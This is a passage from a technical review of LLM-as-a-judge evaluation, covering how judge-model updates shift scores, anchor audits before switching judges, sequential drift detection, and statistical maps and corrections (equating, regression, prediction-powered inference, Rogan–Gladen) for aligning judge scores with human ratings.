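Three of the new judges were more lenient and two were stricter. Gemma's shift is uncertain because the interval for the other proposals includes zero. The two DeepSeek models are a cheaper and a more capable model from the same series, not an older and a newer release. Five pairs are enough to show that new judges aren't always stricter, but too few to show how often they are. Sunkavalli's essay audit also found shifts in both directions.

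Whether a new judge raises or lowers the average score seems to depend on the old judge's mistakes. The old Qwen had scored sound proposals too low, so correcting that raised the average, while the old Gemma had scored flawed proposals too high, so correcting that lowered it. Both new models separated sound from flawed anchors much better than their predecessors.

Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new Gemma was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the highest-rated third. A single correction for severity can't undo these changes. The new scores were also better, with a rank correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open judges. An update can therefore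 improve the grading while making old and new scores impossible to compare.

Mistral became a worse grader after its update, giving 93% of the proposals the same score and leaving 86% of pairs tied. Its written critiques were still specific to each proposal. In a separate test that asked only for a list of defects, the new version listed an average of 8.75 for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the sound ones, whereas the old version had listed more for the sound anchors. The new version could therefore still detect some differences in quality, but its scores reflected almost none of them.

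Changing the temperature did not affect the pile-up. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 code-review tasks, the new Mistral was more lenient than the old one but still distinguished good code from bad. The fault therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, and a test on another task could have missed it.

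Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30% changed with the update. That figure overstates the effect of the new version, because 38% of the top group already differed between two runs of the old one, and the new scores contain so many ties that which proposals make the top 30% is largely arbitrary.

### Testing whether the versions had different information

Two versions might score a proposal differently because one knows more about the subject. If so, giving both the same information should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding one of four kinds of text to the prompt:

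- facts extracted from the proposal, such as its method and datasets
- true but uninformative statements about the same research area, as a placebo
- a short list of the proposal's defects, based on the human reviews
- a list of defects from a different proposal, also as a placebo

Adding the facts to the prompt did little to narrow the gap between versions, which fell from 0.32 to 0.24 standard deviations for Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.23 for Gemma. Adding the uninformative statements instead reduced both gaps to 0.15. The difference between the two treatments could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the content of the facts mattered. The scores seem to have moved merely because the prompt contained extra text of that form.

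The lists of defects gave a less clear result. In an unplanned comparison across Qwen and Gemma, real lists appeared to close more of the gap than mismatched ones. A planned repeat with Mistral found no such effect, although its interval was wide enough to include a moderate one. Mismatched lists lowered the old Qwen's scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by only 0.30, so irrelevant criticism affected the new version less.

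This test rules out a lack of basic facts as the main cause of the gaps, but not differences in expert knowledge. By a rough word-matching measure, the fact packets covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers identified, and the defect lists covered 29%.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a set of anchors before using it to score anything important. The check takes about 200 calls. The anchors should come from the same kind of work the judge will score and include examples known to be good and examples known to be bad.

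| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good work from bad? | One score makes up more than half of all scores, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings correlate less with each other than either version's do with its own repeat run | Grade the old work again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level moved? | More than 10% of the anchors change sides at the pass mark | Calibrate the scores |

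The order of the questions matters because calibration can repair only the third fault. When the researchers drew repeated random samples of the anchors, separation alone flagged the new Mistral only about half the time. The share of the most common score was far more reliable. For healthy judges, about 24 anchors were enough to reach the same diagnosis as all 48, if the sample included both sound and flawed ones.

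They chose these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the GPT and DeepSeek pairs were the first independent tests. In both, the audit found that the judge worked but its scores had shifted, and it recommended calibration. The anchors understated the GPT shift. The two GPT versions disagreed on whether 12.5% of the anchors passed, but they disagreed on about 33% of 220 other proposals. Calibrating on the anchors cut the disagreement on those proposals to 19%, but could not change which proposals were in the top 30%.

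These checks used only the tests for lost resolution and for crossings of the pass mark. Under the full set of rules, the GPT pair should have failed the second question, because the two versions' rankings of the anchors had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, while repeat runs of a single version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Qwen's versions also agreed less with each other than with their own repeats, although Zhang and Yang treat that update mainly as a shift in level. This ranking test makes no allowance for chance or for trivially small changes, so it may flag almost every update. A developer would need to decide in advance how much reordering to tolerate.

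### Twenty reviewers for the same papers

The largest shifts towards strictness appear in peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2027 before the conference announced any decisions. The models used the official review form, on which a rating of 1 or 2 leans towards rejection and 3 or 4 towards acceptance.

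In a test by Guo with criteria fixed in advance, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, meaning it scored them 3 or 4. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. It rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. On 60 papers, the acceptance rate fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and again no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Variation between runs can't explain these drops, because when Guo reran each of the four models on a sample of 24 papers, one to five decisions changed per model.

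The older versions gave higher scores than human reviewers did, and the newer ones gave lower scores. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of initial ICLR reviews.

Scale compression made the change look more dramatic. On the main sample of 24 papers, the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers gave the extreme ratings in 12 of 72. If a judge uses only 2s and 3s, a half-point drop in its average moves half of the papers from acceptance to rejection.

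In six of Guo's eleven comparisons between consecutive generations, the share of favourable ratings fell by 25 to 71 percentage points. In the other five, it changed by 12 points or less. Three of the six falls are not independent evidence, because they compare the same older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with different Gemini 4 models. Over five versions of Opus, the share fell from 82% to 46%, rose to 54%, then fell to 17% and 12%. No OpenAI model rated more than 29% of the papers favourably.

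Guo then changed the instructions to see whether they had caused the gap. The original prompt told the models that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate scores. Removing that sentence left a gap of 74 percentage points between the two Opus versions and 63 between the two Gemini models. When the prompt said that about 30% of papers are accepted and that about the top 30% should get a 3 or 4, the Opus gap widened to 79 points. Opus 5.5 still gave 12% of papers a 3 or 4, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, so neither followed the instruction.

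The software around a judge can also affect its scores. Guo accessed the Claude models through Claude Code, which adds its own instructions to every request. Replacing those instructions with a single line lowered Opus 4.6's favourable share from 82% to 57% but did not change any of Opus 5.5's ratings. An update to Claude Code alone could therefore have made Opus 4.6 look much stricter.

### Harsher critiques or harsher scoring

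A reviewer can become stricter by finding more faults or by giving a lower rating for the same faults. Guo separated the two by removing all scores and recommendations from the critiques, then having each version rate both its own critiques and the other version's. On 79 papers, the favourable share of the full reviews fell by 51 points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5. That splits into three parts:

−51 = −35 (critique) + 14 (scorer) − 30 (verdict), with rounding

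The critique part is the effect of replacing the old critique with the new one. The scorer part is the effect of having the new version, rather than the old one, rate the same critique without seeing the paper. The new version gave higher ratings. The verdict part covers anything else that made the score in each version's full review differ from its rating of its own critique. The scorer part reversed direction on 22 papers where the scorer could also read the paper: the new version rated the same critiques 14 points lower than the old version did, instead of 17 points higher.

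Opus 5.5's critiques contained more criticism as well as stronger language. After another model rewrote them in neutral terms, they listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and swapping them in still lowered the score by 24 points. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. A longer list of mostly valid faults is arguably better reviewing, even if the verdict that follows is too harsh.

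Zhang and Yang found similar variety among open models when they had another model compare the old and new explanations. When a score moved by a point or more, the assessment was essentially unchanged in 46% of cases for Qwen, but only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The new Qwen listed more defects per proposal than the old one, but its overall assessments were more favourable.

The Opus update changed the ranking of papers less than it changed their ratings. Guo also asked each model to place every paper on a scale from the weakest submission (0) to the strongest (100). On 57 papers, these placements had a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two Opus versions, although their favourable shares differed by 44 points. When each version accepted the 30% of papers it placed highest, their decisions matched on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32. Their accuracy against human scores did not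 detectably improve. ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has committed in advance to testing which version predicts them better.

### Replacing a judge with a different model

A developer may also replace the grader with a larger model or one from another company. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested whether such upgrades make a judge more accurate. It compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments.

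Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a clear gain in accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No other step was significant after correction for the 18 comparisons, and successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the paired datasets. On PandaLM, another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. These results show that an upgrade need not improve accuracy. They are little help in predicting whether a new judge's verdicts will match the old one's, because two equally accurate judges can still disagree about many individual answers.

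In the same study, when a weak judge debated with a strong one, its accuracy appeared to rise by as much as 32 percentage points. But in the opening round, the grading program counted every unreadable reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from better-formatted replies. An evaluator who replaces a judge should log the raw replies and the parsing failures, because a new model that formats its answers differently can change the results even if its judgments are the same.

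Switching to another company's model usually disrupts scores more than an update does. Across twelve such switches among their six open judges, Zhang and Yang found shifts of up to 1.6 standard deviations and a median Kendall correlation of 0.30. In the worst case, the two judges gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on 59% of the proposals.

### Did the product get worse, or did the judge change?

When a company uses an AI judge to monitor its chatbot, a change in either one can make the scores fall. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell which one changed by rescoring an anchor set throughout the monitoring.

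The company first records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings of the anchors. The judge then scores a sample of the chatbot's new answers and, at regular intervals, one of the anchors. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if that gap changes, something in the grading has changed.

It is hard to tell whether the gap has moved by more than chance. An ordinary significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the company runs it once, but that risk grows if the company repeats the test after every new observation. In Li's simulations on HelpSteer2, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

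Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every anchor that the judge has become stricter. The money is multiplied each time by

1 + λ(q − g)

In this formula, g is the current gap between the judge's score and the human rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the average gap at the start. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. With five scoring criteria there are ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 units without a real change is at most 10%.

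Suppose q is 0.5 and a stricter judge lowers every anchor score by 0.10, which lowers g by 0.05. With λ at 2, each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1.10, so it passes 100 units after 49 anchors. If the judge scores one anchor for every five new answers, that takes 245 new answers. Real scores are noisy, so detection usually takes longer.

A similar test watches for a fall in the chatbot's own scores. The two alarms together give the verdict:

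- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed enough to detect.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the chatbot alarm, or within a set waiting period after it, the judge has changed.
- If the chatbot alarm goes off and the anchor alarm stays silent through the waiting period, the chatbot has got worse.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2 and on human-rated summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with 200 anchors. Replacing the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, but that was an easy test, because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm that responds only to falling scores.

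Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the chatbot's scores too. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method correctly identified a change in the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. (The paper's summary gives the TL;DR figure as 240 of 240, but its results cover 120 runs.) Half of these runs also included a real decline in the chatbot.

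The method fails if there are too few anchors or the judge scores them too rarely. With 50 anchors and one anchor check for every 20 answers, a simulated change in the judge set off the chatbot alarm long before the anchor alarm, and on HelpSteer2 the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. The recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer.

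When both the chatbot and the judge have changed, the method reports only the judge's change, so a real decline in the chatbot can go unnoticed until somebody recalibrates the judge and checks again. A change that affects only one topic, such as answers about code, is also harder to detect because the anchors cover all topics together. "The judge" here means the whole grading setup, so a new model, an edited prompt and a change in the provider's servers all affect the anchors' scores in the same way. To find out which one caused the shift, the company has to restore the old prompt or the old model version, one at a time, and score the anchors again.

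## Correcting scores with human-rated examples

An evaluator can also use the anchors that reveal a change in a judge to correct the judge's scores. Each anchor has a judge score j and a human score h. The evaluator fits a map from j to h on these pairs and applies it to answers that only the judge has scored.

### Six maps from judge score to human score

The table lists the usual maps, from least to most flexible. SD is the standard deviation, and r is the correlation between judge and human scores. The anchor counts are rough guides for a five-point scale.

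| Map | Corrected score | Assumption | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | j − (judge mean − human mean) | The judge is too lenient or severe by the same amount everywhere | 10–30 |
| Linear equating | human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (j − judge mean) | The two sets of scores differ only in level and spread | 30–100 |
| Regression | human mean + r × (human SD / judge SD) × (j − judge mean) | The average human score rises in a straight line with j | 30–100 |
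| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting curve that never falls | A higher j never means a lower human score on average | 100 or more |
| Equipercentile | Human score at the same percentile as j | Judge and humans scored equally good sets of answers | 100–200 |
| Ordinal probit | A probability for each human score | Humans apply thresholds to a quality that rises with j, with normal error | 100 or more, with several at each score |

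Isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores whenever the human average falls as the judge's score rises. If equal numbers of anchors with judge scores of 6, 7 and 8 have human averages of 2.5, 3.4 and 3.2, it converts both the 7 and the 8 to 3.3, which creates a new tie.

The equipercentile map converts a judge score j to g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J and F_H give the share of judge and human scores at or below a given value. If 60% of the judge's scores are 7 or lower and 60% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 7 becomes a 3. The map depends only on the two score distributions, not on which scores belong to the same example, so even the scores of a judge that rated at random would match the human distribution after mapping.

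### Matching the distribution or minimising the error

Suppose human scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the judge's scores have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Linear equating multiplies a score's distance from the judge's mean by 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 and adds the result to the human mean, so a 4.6 becomes 3.0 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 4.0. It also multiplies the judge's noise by 2.5, so if rerunning the judge typically changes a score by 0.2 points, the corrected score changes by 0.5.

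Regression also multiplies by the correlation, so it stretches an inaccurate judge's scores less. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of the judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

| Correction | A 4.6 becomes | SD of corrected scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0.4 | 2.20 |
| Constant offset | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Linear equating | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
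| Regression | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Every answer gets a 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Linear equating is no more accurate here than ignoring the judge and giving every answer a 3.0. In general, its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human scores, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. For regression, the multiplier is 1 − r². When r is below 0.5, linear equating is less accurate than giving every answer the mean human score. The simple offset does almost as well as regression here because this judge's scores happen to vary about as little as regression's predictions do.

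Regression understates the share of answers that humans score highly. If the scores follow a normal curve, humans give 16% of answers a 4 or more. Linear equating reproduces that share, while regression gives only 2% of answers a 4 or more. A developer should still use regression to get the best estimate of each answer's human score. Reporting the share of excellent answers requires a map that matches the human distribution, even though humans would rate many of the answers it marks as excellent below 4.

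An ordinal probit can serve both purposes because it predicts a probability for each human score instead of a single number. With thresholds midway between whole scores, an answer the judge scored 4.6 would have a 12% chance of a human score of 5, 38% each for a 4 and a 3, 11% for a 2 and 1% for a 1. The mean of this distribution is 3.5, the same as the regression's prediction. Adding up each score's probabilities over all answers recovers the distribution of human scores.

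The number of anchors needed depends on how noisy the scores are. In this example, the gap between human and judge scores has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the estimated offset is typically wrong by 0.28 points with 10 anchors, 0.16 with 30 and 0.09 with 100. The equating multiplier of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.4 with 30 anchors and 0.2 with 100.

### Tests of the maps

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 corrections on five datasets that humans had rated from 1 to 5. The distribution gap in the table is the average distance the judge's scores would have to move to match the distribution of human ratings. All figures are medians, and those for uncorrected scores were calculated from the reported improvements.

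| Correction | Average error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Equipercentile | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Isotonic regression made individual scores more accurate but made their distribution less like that of human scores. The equipercentile map did well on both measures. This is consistent with the calculation above, because regression minimises squared error and the study measured absolute error. The comparison may also favour the equipercentile map, because the paper's charts show each incrementally fitted method at its best point on the test data, while isotonic regression had a single fit.

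Adding more anchors helped little. With 100 anchors, the error was about 9% above the lowest in the same run, and with 200 it was 5% to 6% above. The type of task mattered more than the correction method. On BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric, none of the corrections worked well.

Subasic and colleagues also found that correction narrowed the gap in error between a small judge, GPT-OSS 20B, and GPT-5 from about 0.14 points to no more than 0.02. Their conclusion that cheap judges can replace expensive ones if there are enough good anchors is only partly right, since giving every answer the average human score would close the gap completely. Correction left the median rank correlation with human ratings at 0.49, so a developer who wants to rank answers still needs the better judge.

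Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a linear correction with a much more flexible one. The linear correction is a Bayesian regression that starts from a mild assumption that the judge is right, updates it on the anchors and gives a range of plausible corrections. It can also use information from other rubrics when a new one has few anchors, though the experiment used only one rubric. The flexible correction, called *score transport*, is a small neural network that moves each score in steps towards the reference scale and can fit any smooth curve.

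This experiment used GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers, rather than human ratings, as the reference scores. A formula simulated the scores of an imaginary judge by lowering, compressing and nonlinearly distorting these ratings and adding noise. The last column measures the mismatch between the corrected and reference distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Correction | Anchors | Error in the mean | Average error per answer | Distribution mismatch |
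|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Score transport | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Score transport | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Adding 1,400 anchors did not improve the line, because a straight line cannot correct a curved distortion. Morandi recommends the line for about 100 anchors and score transport for 1,000 or more. The recommendation for 100 anchors rests on a single run in which the line matched the distribution better. Over 50 reruns with fresh noise and new test data, the line's mismatch at 100 anchors averaged 0.060, about the same as score transport's 0.058 in its only run. The better arguments for the line are that it is simple and that a real judge's scores may not follow the curve in the formula.

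Morandi also suggests treating a line slope below about 0.3 as a warning that the judge no longer tracks the reference. This works poorly for a compressed judge, and the correlation r is a safer warning sign. The slope is r × (human SD / judge SD), so a small judge SD can keep the slope high even when r is low. For the judge in the worked example, the slope would not fall to 0.3 until r had fallen to 0.12.

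### What a map cannot repair

As the first section explained, no such map can separate tied answers or put misranked answers back in the right order. To fix either fault, the evaluator has to grade the answers again or get more information about them, such as a finer readout of the judge's probabilities.

Refitting a map can also hide progress. If a company refits an equipercentile map every month so that the scores always have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, its chatbot will average 3.0 every month, however much it improves.

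Freezing the map helps only partly. In the worked example, the judge's score rises by only r × 0.4/1.0 = 0.2 points for each point of human score. If the answers improve by half a point and the judge responds as before, its average rises from 4.2 to 4.3. The frozen regression converts that to 3.13 and linear equating converts it to 3.25, but the true average is 3.5. Both maps were fitted to the old answers, when a 4.3 was more likely than it is now to be an ordinary answer that scored high by chance, so the company needs human ratings of some of the new answers.

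### Correcting an average

Many evaluations need only an average, such as a benchmark score, and that is easier to correct than individual scores. In *prediction-powered inference*, people rate a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers − average of (j − h) on the sample

Suppose the judge averages 4.20 on 5,000 answers. On 100 of them, it averages 4.25 and people average 3.10, a gap of 1.15. Subtracting that gap from 4.20 gives a corrected average of 3.05. If the 100 answers are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The judge's scores adjust for the sampled answers being slightly better than the rest, which lowers the estimate from the human average of 3.10 to 3.05.

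A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. When the judge has scored far more answers than people have, the best λ is close to the regression slope, and each human rating adds about as much precision as 1/(1 − r²) ratings would without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 human ratings give an estimate about as precise as 278 would without a judge. At 0.5 the equivalent is only 133, so a mediocre judge saves little human effort once its bias is removed.

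For pass/fail verdicts there is an older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical screening. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers that it fails:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity). If it passes 72% of all answers, the estimated share that are actually good is (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, along with a confidence interval and a method of dividing the human labels between good and bad answers to make the interval as short as possible.

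The correction magnifies errors when its denominator, known as Youden's J, is small. For a typical feedback judge in Jain and colleagues' study, J is about 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and their simulations show the same.

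Recent applications show three ways the Rogan–Gladen correction can fail. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23, and no correction can recover defects from a judge that reports none. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, but the interval ran from −0.146 to 0.197, so the sign of the difference remained unknown.

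*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a better example to follow. Its judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, giving a J of 0.84. The confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both rates and for differences between papers. The correction still assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs the judge classified.

Prediction-powered inference also needs a minimum number of human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ran about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no real difference to find. Nine tests with the correction kept false positives near the intended rate, while ordinary tests on raw judge scores did not. But with very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, so the accompanying software reports no result when there are fewer than 15.

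### Comparing two models

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for other models, provided the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model's answers. Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage because it needs human ratings of each model's own answers.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key shows which answers are correct. The models being judged were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Mistral Large was one of two judges. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

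| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.009 | +0.149 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large deficit, with an interval from −0.493 to −0.194. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both models, but the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval also excluded the true value.

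Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report each model's J and the difference in J between the two models. Evaluators can use these figures to detect a problem with a shared correction, but not to rule one out. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant gap between two models that were practically equal.

### Choosing the anchors

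How an evaluator should choose anchors depends on the correction method. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of the answers, or weights that correct for uneven sampling. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can pick equal numbers of good and bad answers, because the method uses the judge's error rate within each group. With regression, an evaluator can choose answers by judge score if the relationship between judge and human scores is linear, but choosing by human score distorts the slope. The balanced anchors that Zhang and Yang recommend for auditing a new judge are therefore unsuitable for correcting its average score unless the evaluator reweights them.

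In pairwise leaderboards, "anchor" also means the one model whose answers the judge compares with every other model's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from judging every pair of models.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was a mid-strength model, Gemma 3 27B, with a Kendall correlation of 0.96, and the worst was the strongest model, o3, with 0.82. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts couldn't help rank them. Even a good anchor leaves many uninformative prompts. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the informative ones, an evaluator would need 1,012 to 1,372 prompts, more than the benchmark contains.

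The full ranking comes from the same judge, so agreement with it can't reveal the judge's own biases. Against human votes from Chatbot Arena, o3 was again the worst anchor, at 0.32, but Qwen3 32B was the best, at 0.58, ahead of Gemma at 0.51. Both comparisons support avoiding extreme models as anchors, but the best choice among the middling models depends on which comparison is used.

### Correcting the human ratings

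All these methods pass on the errors of the people who rated the anchors. If those raters were half a point too lenient, the corrected judge will be too. Random error in the human ratings also distorts any correction that matches the judge's score distribution to theirs. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a quarter of their variance is rating error. The true standard deviation is then about 0.87, so linear equating, which matches the judge's standard deviation to the 1.0, stretches the judge's scores too far.

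*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings from an OpenAI study in which 15 people scored summaries on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people and language models. Agreement between raters was modest, with weighted kappas of 0.31 to 0.50. Some raters were consistently lenient, and one was severe and tended to avoid the ends of the scale. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, above the human-written summaries and the model with the highest raw average.

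The new ranking is doubtful because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source's summaries. They could not estimate a joint model that included the source. Separate models don't share a zero point unless something links them, so part of the change in ranking may come from fitting them separately. They present the work as a proof of concept. Even a sound joint model would define the true score as what the raters have in common after adjusting for each rater's severity, so a preference shared by all fifteen would remain.

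### Corrections without human ratings

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method for limiting a judge's sensitivity to irrelevant features. The method measures how far the scores move when, for example, the formatting of an answer changes, then pulls all scores towards a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that another change of the same kind has at most a small probability δ of moving the scores by more than a chosen amount τ. On Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores of four judges kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

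This method measures each score against the one the same judge would have given without the irrelevant change, so it guarantees stability but not accuracy. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would satisfy the guarantee perfectly. The guarantee comes from pulling the scores together, which shrinks real differences in quality by the same factor as the unwanted ones. It doesn't depend on the noise, because the proof sets only an upper limit on how much noise is added.

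*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the consensus of several judges as the truth. Ten language models compared one another's answers, and each judge's verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A small neural network then learned to adjust how much each verdict counted, so that every judge's ratings moved closer to the average of all ten. Its inputs include how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have written, which helps it detect self-preference.

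The researchers tested the trained network on 100 new prompts for which they had human judgments.

| Ratings | SD between judges | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges, uncorrected | 194 | 0.65 |
| Individual judges, corrected | 71 | 0.81 |
| Corrected without the judge's own answer | 66 | 0.51 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | – | 0.89 |

Without the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed most with one another and least with people, so greater agreement between judges isn't evidence that a correction has worked. The plain average did better than the corrected judges, so anyone who can afford to run all ten judges doesn't need the network. It could still help a developer who runs only one. These correlations are imprecise, however, because only ten models were rated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that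 most of the judges share.
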